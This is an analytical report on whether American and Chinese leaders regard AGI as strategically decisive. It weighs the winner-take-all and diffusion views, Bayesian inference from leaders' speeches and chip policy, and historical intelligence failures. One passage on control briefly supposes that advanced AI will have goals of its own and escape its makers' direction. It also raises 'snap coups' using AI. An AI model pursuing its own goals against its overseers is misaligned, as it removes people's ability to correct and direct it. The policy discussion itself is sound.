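# Whether American and Chinese leaders believe artificial general intelligence is strategically decisive

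## What it would mean for AGI to be strategically decisive

People who study the rivalry between the United States and China in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what the two governments think they are competing for. Some think both governments believe that the first country to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) would gain lasting dominance over all others. Others think Beijing, and perhaps Washington, sees AI much as earlier governments saw electricity, as a source of wealth and military strength that favours the countries that use it most widely. A government that expects a single, final winner has reasons to take risks that would look foolish to one that expects decades of gradual gain.

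### The terms

AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Researchers have not agreed on a more exact definition. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, describes a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) faults this wording for leaving out physical skills such as walking. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts tests that psychologists use on people, gives ten abilities equal weight, and scores OpenAI's GPT-5 at 57%, including zero for storing new long-term memories. Models have improved a great deal since then, but this uneven profile shows why the definition matters. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the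 systems of 2025 fail this standard because it requires parity across the whole range of abilities. A looser standard could pass the same systems, so two politicians can look at one model and disagree in good faith about whether AGI has arrived. The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is also ambiguous, since it can mean "general-purpose AI".

Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses the best people in every field, but in Washington the word now has a second meaning. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order borrows the existing statutory definition of AI. Giella (2026) quotes that definition in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes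 confusion among federal agencies*. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, including a spam filter. An American official who talks about leading the world in SI may therefore mean only AI in general.

A general-purpose technology, such as steam power or electricity, is one that many industries can use and that changes how each of them works. Diffusion is its spread through an economy, a government or an army.

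A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that this is relative, since a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage that writers often conflate. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most contests, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it from the most extreme actions. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also negate the nuclear deterrent, leaving its rivals to survive at its discretion. Only a strategic monopoly is fully decisive, but people giving speeches about AI seldom make clear which level they mean.

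### The winner-take-all view

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) gives the name "dominance doctrine" to the belief that the first state to hold AGI gains lasting dominance, and reconstructs the argument for it from its proponents' writings. On this view, once AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI, human researchers no longer limit the pace of progress, and the country with the best systems improves them fastest. If chips or energy become the bottleneck, AI can work on those too. The leader then uses its systems for weapons research until it can disarm its rivals quickly and with little damage to itself. After that, it can shut down every other AI programme by threat or by attack, which prevents any rival from catching up.

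Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment firm focused on AGI, wrote that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage and that the free world's survival was at stake in the race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make the military argument most forcefully. They say superintelligence would speed up all later military innovation, so a list of the weapons it might produce understates its military importance. They compare a state that alone possessed it to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

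Much of the view's strength comes from simple arithmetic about growth. Suppose one country trails another by six months. If AI capability, on whatever measure, doubles once a year, the follower is at about 70% of the leader's level, which is a minor disadvantage. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same six-month lag puts the leader 64 times ahead, even though the follower has not slowed down. This is why someone can expect the gap to become unbridgeable even if the lag in months stays constant.

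### The general-purpose-technology view

The rival view holds that AI adds to national power through wide use over decades, with no finish line. Its best-known advocate is the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* examines past industrial revolutions. His central claim, as summarised in *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz 2024), is that broad adoption across many sectors, rather than dominance in a few leading industries, drives long-run growth and decides which nations rise. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but Ding argues that the United States pulled ahead because it had more engineers able to spread machine tools from one industry to the next. In an interview with Wang (2025), *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, he again said that the countries that took the lead had not necessarily monopolised the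 cutting-edge inventions. *Engines of Power* (2021) applies the comparison between AI and electricity to military affairs.

This view is compatible with AI being powerful and AGI being possible. Its advocates argue that an invention brings benefits only after firms and armies have trained people, reorganised work and built supporting infrastructure, and that a rival can still do all of this after losing the race to the invention. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, challenges the other side in *China, the United States, and the AI Race*. If both countries reach AGI perhaps six months apart, he asks, what will happen in those months to put the winner in a categorically different position?

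Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject the analogy with electricity because it hides the danger to national security, and they compare AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technology instead. A deeper problem with the analogy is that AI could do research that improves AI, whereas electricity could not improve itself. Someone can therefore accept all of Ding's history and still hold that AI will be the first exception, and evidence about earlier technologies such as steam engines cannot settle the disagreement. The winner-take-all view, however, has no known historical example. The nearest is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted four years, from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

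### Six beliefs inside the winner-take-all view

"AGI will be decisive" sounds like one belief. It contains at least six, and a leader can hold some of them without the others.

| Belief | What it asserts | What a leader who doubts only this one might do |
|---|---|---|
| Attainability | AI can reach human level at nearly all cognitive work | Fund narrower systems and put them to use |
| Nearness | It will happen within the next few years | Build up chips, energy and talent with no emergency programme |
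| Compounding | A small lead grows into a large one | Accept a close second place |
| Exclusion | The winner can shut the loser out | Let the rival pay for breakthroughs, then copy them |
| Conversion | AGI turns into military and political power | Compete for markets and trust to nuclear deterrence |
| Control | The maker can make AGI do what it wants | Fear its own project as well as the rival's, and look for joint limits |

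In political speech, it is easy to confuse whether AGI is attainable with whether it is near. A leader may think that AI will decide the century, and spend accordingly, while regarding AGI as distant or fanciful. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the two countries agree that whoever has the most powerful AI will win the coming decades economically and militarily. A leader could accept that claim with or without expecting AGI soon. Experts also disagree about the timing. Many heads of the leading AI companies believe that performance will keep rising predictably with more data and computing power. If it does, superintelligence could come within three to five years, according to Segal in *The AI Balance of Power*, though other researchers are more sceptical.

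Whether a lead compounds is also separate from whether it excludes rivals, since even a fast-growing lead can be copied. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and his co-author treat how easily rivals could catch up as one of the main unknowns for American strategy. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) list espionage, stolen model parameters and distillation (training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one) among the ways a follower could catch up cheaply, and advanced hardware and experienced staff among the things that are hard to steal. They treat a lead that feeds on itself until catching up becomes impossible as the extreme case, and do not assume it will happen. If copying is easy, even superintelligence would give its first owner only a brief advantage.

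The outcome then depends on what the owner can convert its lead into within that window. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang name candidates for weapons that might overturn nuclear deterrence: sensors that make the ocean transparent and expose missile submarines, systems that find mobile launchers on land, and a missile defence good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. Each would be hard to achieve. Finding the submarines would not be enough if the launchers on land survived, and most of this hardware has to be built, tested and deployed at a large scale, which software alone cannot do. Cyberweapons are a more plausible route for a state with little time because they need no factories, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang class an attack on a rival's critical infrastructure as subnuclear. They also argue that tireless AI agents would turn capital into labour, so that a nation's power would come to depend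 on its stock of chips. That economic shift could be enormously important, but it could take years.

Control gets the least attention in talk of a race, but without it the rest of the chain is of little use to the winner. Amadori and colleagues find that control is what divides people who expect dominance from people who expect extinction. Both groups foresee fast progress and enormous power, but they disagree about whether anyone will be able to direct it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a plan to gain a decisive advantage through advanced AI may be flawed from the start, because the AI will probably have goals of its own. Control is also a domestic problem. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which the faction or company that operates the system uses it against its own government. A head of state might therefore doubt the government's control over the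 engineers, even while trusting them to control the system.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hold some of these beliefs without the others. They think sole possession of superintelligence could give a state overwhelming power. But they expect rivals to sabotage any state that tries to gain that monopoly, and they think letting AI improve itself at full speed would probably lead to a loss of control. They therefore recommend deterrence over a race to get superintelligence first.

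Because the conclusion depends on six beliefs, a leader can think each one likely and the conclusion unlikely. A leader who gave each belief an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, should give all six together only about 26%. The beliefs are not independent, since anyone convinced that AI will soon automate its own research will rate both nearness and compounding highly, so the true figure for such a person would be higher. A leader who thinks the conclusion unlikely might still spend heavily to guard against it when the feared outcome is permanent subjection to a rival.

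### Whose beliefs count

In this report, leaders are the people who can commit the state. In Washington they are the president, the cabinet, Congress, and the civilian and military heads of the Pentagon. Congress matters because it controls the money and can force the executive to study a question. In December 2025 it ordered the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee under the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Among other tasks, the committee must assess any pursuit of AGI by America's adversaries, and its report is due by 31 January 2027. The text of the law, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), does not define AGI.

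Fewer people make the decisions in Beijing. Xi Jinping heads the Communist Party, the state and the armed forces. The Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Party, sets broad policy, and the State Council, China's cabinet, turns it into programmes for ministries and provinces. The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, commands the People's Liberation Army. Chinese technology firms have their own interests, but Segal has little doubt that the Party sets long-term strategy and steers private companies towards it.

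Statements by company chiefs and advisers are only indirect evidence of what national leaders believe. In the United States, the companies that build frontier models hold much of the knowledge about what those models can do, so officials depend on them to understand the technology. But as Sullivan and Feldman observe, Washington does not own the leading laboratories or decide what they build, many of them are betting on superintelligence, and their incentives do not always match the country's interests. A chief executive who describes a race with China for AGI may be sincere, and may also want permits, contracts or lighter regulation. The statement is evidence about the company, and is evidence about the president only if there is some sign that the president took it in. The same applies to a Chinese founder and Xi. Advisers are closer to leaders, but their statements are still evidence of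 what a leader hears, which may differ from what the leader concludes.

Writers on the subject often treat the views of people outside government as evidence of what leaders believe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asserts that some key decision makers take the pursuit of a decisive advantage seriously, and the sources it cites include Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Neither held public office. Their influence on officials is a reasonable hypothesis, but it needs its own evidence, judged by the same standards for the United States and China.

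### The position in late 2026

American companies have the strongest models. Chinese developers make the best cheap open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. VandeHei puts them about half a year behind the American frontier, but cautions that nobody has a firm way to measure the gap and that every new release changes the estimates. In 2025 Trump's AI adviser David Sacks put it at three to six months, a figure Froman quotes with some doubt. AI does a growing share of AI research inside the leading laboratories, and the compounding belief depends on this process, so the same lag in months may now mean a larger difference in capability. China leads in electricity supply, refined minerals and industrial robots, which would matter more in a long contest to put AI to use than in a short race to a single breakthrough.

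## How to infer what leaders believe from what they say and do

Outsiders have to infer what Xi Jinping and Donald Trump expect of AGI from what each man says, signs and funds, all of which can have causes other than belief. Intelligence agencies face the same problem with foreign governments' intentions, and their experience suggests a workable procedure. An analyst states the rival hypotheses, writes down what each predicts, and ranks the sources by authority and audience. The analyst then separates statements that commit a leader to little from actions that require a real sacrifice, looks for other explanations, and only then revises how likely each hypothesis is.

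### Hypotheses and predictions

An analyst who tests only the winner-take-all view will find support for it almost everywhere, because a government that thinks AI is merely very useful also funds laboratories, tries to attract engineers and worries about rivals. The general-purpose-technology view is the obvious alternative. A third possibility, which is easy to forget, is that the leader is unsure about AGI and is preparing in case it proves decisive.

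| | Winner-take-all view | General-purpose-technology view | Unsure, and insuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Goes mainly to a few frontier projects, at the expense of other programmes | Goes mainly to adoption, training and infrastructure | Goes to both, in amounts the state can afford to lose |
| Advanced chips | The state refuses to sell them to the rival, even at a high commercial price | The state sells when the trade looks worth the military risk | The state holds back the best and sells the rest |
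| Model parameters | The state guards them closely | The state lets firms release them, to speed adoption | The state guards only the most advanced |
| News that the rival is ahead | Emergency measures, perhaps sabotage | Copying and faster adoption | More spending and more spying |

Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes CIA research in which analysts tried to make this kind of comparison exact. Zlotnick calls evidence "diagnostic" when it is more likely under one hypothesis than another. Subsidies for chip factories fit all three columns of the table, so even large ones are almost useless for telling the hypotheses apart. For each hypothesis, the CIA's analysts judged only how likely the new evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. Zlotnick thought this freed them from having to defend positions they had already taken. It helps to write the predictions down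 before the evidence arrives, since a clever analyst can make almost any hypothesis fit an event that has already happened.

### Rank and audience

Evidence of what leaders believe can be ranked on two separate scales, authority and audience. A president's campaign speech has high authority, because the president can commit the state, but the audience gives the speaker strong reason to perform. A ministry's internal memo has much less authority, but its writer has less reason to posture. The best evidence ranks high on both scales: a signed order, a budget, or the record of a private meeting at which the leader made a decision. Ministers' public speeches rank lower, advisers' articles lower still, and interviews with company founders near the bottom. Chinese Party texts have their own ranking.

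The source's interests also matter. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warns that AI companies' interests may diverge from those of their home state. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recommends that if Washington took over AGI development, it should keep the office that tracks China's progress separate from the teams building AGI, because the builders might exaggerate that progress to justify going faster. Readers can be similarly skeptical of any source that gets more funding when it describes a greater threat.

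### Why public statements are weak evidence

A statement is "cheap talk" when the speaker loses little by making it, whether or not it is true. Calling AGI a race the nation must win may help a leader pass a budget, get better terms in trade talks, or convince a rival that competing is hopeless, so leaders can sound more convinced than they are.

A government that privately expects AGI to be decisive, and knows it is behind, has good reason to play down that belief and talk about shared benefits and cooperation, so that the country ahead neither speeds up nor attacks. Mild public language is therefore weak evidence that a government does not hold the winner-take-all view. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders said publicly that their growing military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Aerial photographs later confirmed missiles there that could reach targets deep inside the United States.

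Zlotnick also uses those assurances to argue that even an honest statement becomes weaker evidence over time, because governments reconsider, so analysts should revisit old evidence and give it less weight. The problem is worse with AI, since a leader's remark about AGI from 2023 is poor evidence of what the same person thinks after the advances of 2026.

### Costly signals and their limits

A costly signal is an action whose costs would deter someone who did not hold the belief it suggests. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders sink costs when they incur them up front, for example by mobilising troops. They tie their hands when they make a commitment that a domestic audience will punish them for abandoning. In AI, a leader could sink costs by diverting scarce electricity from factories to a government training cluster, or tie their hands by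 promising voters AGI by a fixed date. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* applies the idea to AI policy and counts political and reputational costs as well as financial ones.

An action is stronger evidence that a leader believes in AGI the more a non-believer would lose by taking it, compared with a believer. The amount spent may matter little. A $100 billion data centre is poor evidence if it will earn the money back by renting out computing power to ordinary businesses. Giving up a profitable export is better evidence. Some bluffing is still possible. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) models military mobilisation, which costs money but also improves the chance of winning a war, and finds that states can still bluff with it. Leaders might likewise buy chips to impress a rival, since the chips would have other uses.

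Actions can also mislead when a state lacks the means to act on its beliefs. A leader may be desperate for AGI but unable to build huge clusters because the country is short of advanced chips, so the size of its clusters measures supply. How the state uses the chips it has is more informative, especially how many it reserves for frontier training when hospitals, factories and the army want them too. In a country with plenty of chips, large clusters may reflect what private investors believe, while the head of state has hardly thought about AGI.

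Some events change a belief instead of revealing it. President Kennedy warned several times in 1962 that the United States would take a grave view of strategic missiles in Cuba. He was trying to dissuade Moscow, so the warnings should have lowered an analyst's estimate of the odds that missiles were on their way, or left it unchanged. Zlotnick observes that an analyst reasoning mechanically would have raised the odds, on the grounds that Kennedy was more likely to give such warnings if missiles were coming. American limits on chip exports create the same difficulty for anyone studying Beijing, because they are evidence about American beliefs but may also have persuaded Chinese officials that AI is too important to depend on imports.

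Before drawing conclusions from an action, the analyst lists the motives that could lead someone who doesn't believe AGI is decisive to take it. A government might sell advanced chips to a rival for the revenue, for a concession elsewhere, because the manufacturer lobbied well, or to keep the rival dependent on foreign suppliers. Someone convinced that AGI is winner-take-all might also want to keep the rival dependent, which makes the sale harder to interpret.

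### A worked example with invented numbers

Zlotnick points out in *A Theorem for Prediction* that evidence seldom settles the case for one hypothesis and usually only shifts the odds. By Bayes' theorem, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose an analyst gives a 30% chance that a certain president holds the winner-take-all view. (The numbers here are invented.) The president then gives a speech saying that the nation must win the race to AGI. The analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that a president who held the view would give such a speech, and a 60% chance that one who didn't would give it anyway, because the line is popular. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.5, which raises the odds from 3 to 7 to 4.5 to 7, or a probability of about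 39%.

Later the president approves the sale of advanced chips to the rival, as real American presidents have done. The analyst puts the probability of this at 0.2 if the president holds the view and 0.5 if not, a ratio of 0.4. The odds that the president holds the view fall to 1.8 to 7, a probability of about 20%, which is lower than before the speech.

Other analysts will dispute these likelihoods, and the result is more sensitive to some disputes than to others.

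| Reading of the evidence | Speech: if held / if not | Sale: if held / if not | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original analyst | 0.9 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.5 | 20% |
| Every president talks like this | 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.2 / 0.5 | 15% |
| Believers also sell, to keep the rival dependent | 0.9 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.5 | 34% |
| A believer would almost never sell | 0.9 / 0.6 | 0.05 / 0.5 | 6% |

Dismissing the speech lowers the estimate by only five points, whereas different readings of the sale produce estimates from 6% to 34%. An analyst with limited time should therefore investigate why the president approved the sale rather than parse speeches. The starting estimate also matters. Someone who began at 60% and accepted all the original likelihoods would finish at 47%.

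Analysts can give repeated statements too much weight. If the president gives five such speeches and the analyst multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each, the probability rises from 30% to 76% from speeches alone. That would be right only if each speech were independent evidence. If one speechwriter supplied the same line for all five, together they deserve little more weight than one speech.

Critics of the CIA's experiments objected that analysts would never agree on the numbers. Zlotnick reports the reply that analysts disagree just as much when they use words, but the disagreement is harder to see. Hard problems are still hard with numbers, though. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, which covers three CIA projects that used the method, describes the results of the most complex one, on the Middle East, as the least satisfying. Inferring what two governments believe about a technology that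 does not yet fully exist is probably no easier.

### The usual errors

Mirror-imaging means assuming that other people see a situation as the analyst would in their place. An American who expects superintelligence soon may assume that Beijing does too. Analysts also tend to treat a state as a single actor. When a ministry does one thing and the army another, analysts look for a hidden plan, although the two may simply disagree. Another mistake is to treat a colonel's article or a founder's interview as national policy. Translations can also mislead English readers by giving only one meaning of the ambiguous Chinese term for AGI.

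The historical errors below are much easier to see now than they were at the time. Hindsight can mislead anyone studying past mistakes, and the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles first written for the agency's analysts, has a chapter on it.

### The German atomic bomb

On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb and Germany's interest in it. Einstein (1939) pointed out that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. He suggested a link to Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior German Foreign Office official and a physicist attached to a Berlin institute that was repeating American uranium research. HistoryNet recounts that the Germans later quickly rebuilt a Norwegian heavy-water plant after Allied raids damaged it. All this was consistent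 with a bomb programme, but also with a modest attempt to build a reactor, which was what the heavy water was for.

Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, conclude that Germany never started a bomb programme. Its uranium project cost about 10 million marks, while the Manhattan Project cost $2 billion, roughly 500 times as much at the 1940 exchange rate. In Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had worked out in a few days in 1940 how a bomb could function. Nobody in Germany did equivalent work, so German officials never had a basis for deciding whether to build a bomb.

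Allied scientists knew how capable their German colleagues were and assumed they had seen the same possibility and felt the same urgency. They also treated Germany as a single actor, though the army's ordnance office gave the project little real support. When the Germans captured a cyclotron in Copenhagen that could have made plutonium for study, Werner Heisenberg, their leading physicist, blocked plans to bring it to Germany. Von Weizsäcker, whose family connection had worried Einstein, helped him.

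Published research was better evidence. German journals carried some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by physicists whom a crash programme would have needed full-time. Peierls read the German literature for the first few years of the war and concluded that there was no crash programme. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the American bomb laboratory, examined a German paper that appeared to show ignorance of a decisive point, but he warned that the ignorance might be feigned. He was right to consider deception, though keeping so many leading physicists busy with other research would have taken them away from any real bomb programme.

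In November 1944, Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of the Allied mission that followed the advancing armies into Europe, established that Germany had no atomic bomb and was not likely to have one soon. By then, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, the American project's purpose was already shifting from deterring Germany to using the weapon first. Doubts about a German bomb were never likely to stop the American project, because even a small chance of a Nazi monopoly looked intolerable.

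Historians still disagree about what Germany's wartime nuclear scientists intended, even though the Allies captured the scientists and about 400 of their secret reports. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, holds that whether they tried to build a bomb depends on what one means by trying, while Popp and colleagues say they did not try. Speeches and budgets are unlikely to give more certainty about what leaders in Beijing or Washington believe.

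### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik that October. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that he was turning out missiles "like sausages". He was the highest-ranking source possible, but he was bluffing. Belfield's *Are you really in a race?*, which draws largely on the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, reports that the Soviets had decided against an ICBM build-up in 1958.

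American intelligence at first had few good sources inside the Soviet Union (Bird 2013, *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*), and the agencies filled the gap with different estimates. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the 1960 forecasts of how many ICBMs the Soviets would have on launchers in mid-1961: 200 from the Air Force, 150 from the CIA, and 50 from the Army and Navy. The highest figure came from the service that operated America's own ICBMs, which is a reason to treat it with caution but does not prove bad faith.

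An interagency group concluded in April 1960 that the Soviets had only one operational ICBM site, yet the high estimates survived for more than a year. In its June estimate, which included a section on relevant Soviet statements, the CIA (1961) still assumed 50 to 100 launchers. According to a memorandum in the State Department's published records, views within the government then ranged from "a few" to 125, and the official figure was probably too high. In September, a new *National Intelligence Estimate*, also in those records, cut the figure to between 10 and 25. Belfield puts the Soviet number at four, against about forty American missiles, but wrongly attributes that finding to the June estimate.

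RAND's analysts calculated that a few hundred Soviet missiles could destroy most American bombers on the ground. They assumed that Soviet leaders had seen this too and would pay for the missiles. When Ellsberg learned how few missiles there were, he reasoned that the Soviets could have built many more in the three years since their first test and had chosen not to, so they were probably not bent on world conquest. If a state can afford an action that would advance a goal and doesn't take it, that is good evidence that it doesn't have the goal. The evidence was not conclusive here, because the first Soviet ICBM was bulky and slow to fuel, so even an ambitious planner might have waited for a better one. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the early estimates reasonable, although erroneous, which seems fair for the late 1950s but too generous for early 1961.

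Hastings-Woodhouse sees a recent parallel in the panic over R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Commentators called it a "Sputnik moment", but later analysis suggested that its performance was predictable from existing trends. R1 was evidence of what a Chinese company could do, but much weaker evidence of what Xi expected of AGI.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

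Rivals were less committed than they looked in the cases of the German bomb and the missile gap, but governments have also underestimated real programmes. As Belfield notes, American estimators thought the Soviet Union would need about a decade to build an atomic bomb. It tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

The biological case is worse. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty provided for no routine inspections, so a government that planned to cheat could easily sign it, and the Soviet signature was weak evidence of Soviet intentions. Much of the work took place in nominally civilian institutes. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk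 and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. American officials suspected an accident at a weapons plant, but Western governments did not grasp the scale of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

According to Belfield, the Soviets wrongly assumed that the Americans would cheat on the treaty, and they built their programme at least partly in response to an American one that no longer existed.

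Satellites can photograph a large data centre and its power supply, just as they can photograph missile launchers in the open. But the purpose of the computing inside is harder to identify, much as a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that inspectors inside a data centre would find no physical trace to distinguish permitted computing from prohibited computing. Failing to find a secret AGI project is therefore meaningful evidence that none exists if the project would need enormous new clusters, but very weak evidence if it could run inside existing commercial data centres.

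## What American leaders say about AGI

American leaders often say that the United States must beat China in AI. They say much less about what winning would involve, and their prepared remarks seldom mention AGI. Most of their statements express only one or two of the six beliefs that make up the winner-take-all view, and some contradict another of the six.

### The Biden administration

On 24 October 2024 President Joe Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. It directed the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and warned of "losing ground to strategic competitors". It focused on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and did not make AGI a goal. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, presented it the same day at the National Defense University in Washington. He said that a country with the best models could still fall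 behind a rival that deployed its own faster. This resembles Jeffrey Ding's argument about diffusion, applied to the military.

Biden went further in his farewell address on 15 January 2025. He called AI "the most consequential technology of our time, perhaps of all time", and said that America, not China, must lead its development. As a departing president, he had no election to win and little left to negotiate, so he had less reason than usual to exaggerate. But someone who expected AI to be like electricity, only more important, could have said the same thing. Biden also warned that AI without safeguards could threaten Americans' rights and security, so he did not assume that AI would stay under control.

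Sullivan's later opposition to chip sales does not necessarily mean he thinks superintelligence is imminent. In December 2025, after Trump approved sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China, Sullivan told *The New York Times*, "This decision is nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that the critics' concerns depend on superintelligence being imminent, and that AI progress had plateaued. The claim about a plateau now looks wrong. The claim about the critics was doubtful from the start, because an official who thinks the army that uses AI most widely will win wars has good reason to keep chips from a rival, whenever superintelligence arrives.

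### Vance and the AI Action Plan

Vice President JD Vance told heads of government and company chiefs at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He also said that AI would make workers more productive and would never replace human beings. Taken literally, the second claim denies that AGI is attainable. But a politician who courts industrial workers would say this whatever he believed, so it is weak evidence of what he privately expects.

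In a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and the two countries race to superintelligence. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause development if AI became dangerous, Vance said he did not know, because of the "arms race component". He asked whether Americans would find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if America paused and China did not. Vance came closer than any other elected American leader in 2025 to saying that the winner could keep the loser from catching up. But he was explaining why he was unsure about a pause, and a leader who thought that outcome merely possible would give the same answer.

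The administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. The plan describes a race for "global dominance" and compares it to the space race. It predicts that the country with the "largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Unlike reaching the Moon first, that lead can be lost from one year to the next. According to the plan, slow adoption by large organisations holds AI back more than any shortage of good models. The plan also encourages companies to release open-weight models, whereas someone who expected the first AGI to be strategically decisive would want to guard model parameters closely.

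At the launch of the Action Plan, Trump said of the AI race that "America is going to win it". Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) reports that people who promote the idea of a race have several goals, including research breakthroughs, control of technical standards, and AGI or superintelligence. An official can therefore promise to win the race without choosing among these goals. The Action Plan is better evidence than the speech because it commits departments to specific work, and most of that work concerns infrastructure, adoption and exports.

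### Sacks, Krishnan and market share

Two of Trump's advisers rejected parts of the winner-take-all view. David Sacks, who led the White House's AI policy and co-signed the plan, wrote on X on 9 August 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said these narratives had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. As evidence against this kind of compounding lead, he pointed out that the best models were clustering around similar scores, that companies kept overtaking one another, and that models were specialising.

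After OpenAI released GPT-5, Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser on AI, called the notion of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had effectively proved wrong. He and David Sacks both judged success by market share. In their view, the United States wins if most of the world runs American models on American chips, and loses if it runs Chinese ones.

Market share would be an odd test for someone who expected AGI to be decisive. If the first country to build it could shut down every rival programme, earlier sales of computing would matter little except as a way to fund research. But both men were also defending a policy of exporting American chips, and market share is the measure that makes such exports look best. It is unclear whether their views led them to the policy or the policy led them to argue this way.

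Both statements are also old by the standards of the field. Sacks based his argument on the absence of a rapid take-off in mid-2025, before AI was doing a large share of the research in the leading laboratories. He could change his mind in response to what has happened since without contradicting himself. The statements are good evidence of what the White House was hearing when it wrote the Action Plan, but weaker evidence of what its officials believe now.

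### Bessent's warnings

Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, used the starkest language in 2026. He has called himself "one of the point people on our AI policy" and the point person on the economic relationship with China. He speaks for the administration with more authority than an adviser, but he negotiates with Beijing, so he has reasons to choose his words for effect.

On 15 April, Scott Bessent told a *Wall Street Journal* event in Washington, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over". Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, presents his remarks as a countdown. Bessent said AI would begin to shape daily life much more broadly in only "a year, maybe 18 months", but he gave no date for AGI.

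In the same remarks he called AI the "table stakes", the money a gambler must put down to join a game, which does not by itself win anything. He put the American lead over China at three to six months. If that were enough for a final victory, the United States would already have won, so he must have had something else in mind. He measured progress by America's share of the world's AI computing power, which he said had risen from the 30s to the 50s in percentage terms and would reach 70 to 80% within a few years.

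Mythos, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding weaknesses in software, may explain Bessent's tone. He praised it as a revolutionary step. Days earlier, he and Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, had summoned the largest banks to discuss the cyber risks it created. Someone who had just spent a week on those risks could easily conclude that falling behind China would be disastrous, without having any view about AGI.

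Bessent told the Economic Club of New York on 23 June that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us". According to *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026), this placed it above safety and job losses. Bessent said the Chinese were willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead". On this account, a lead gives the United States influence over a rival it still negotiates with, which is much less than a decisive strategic advantage.

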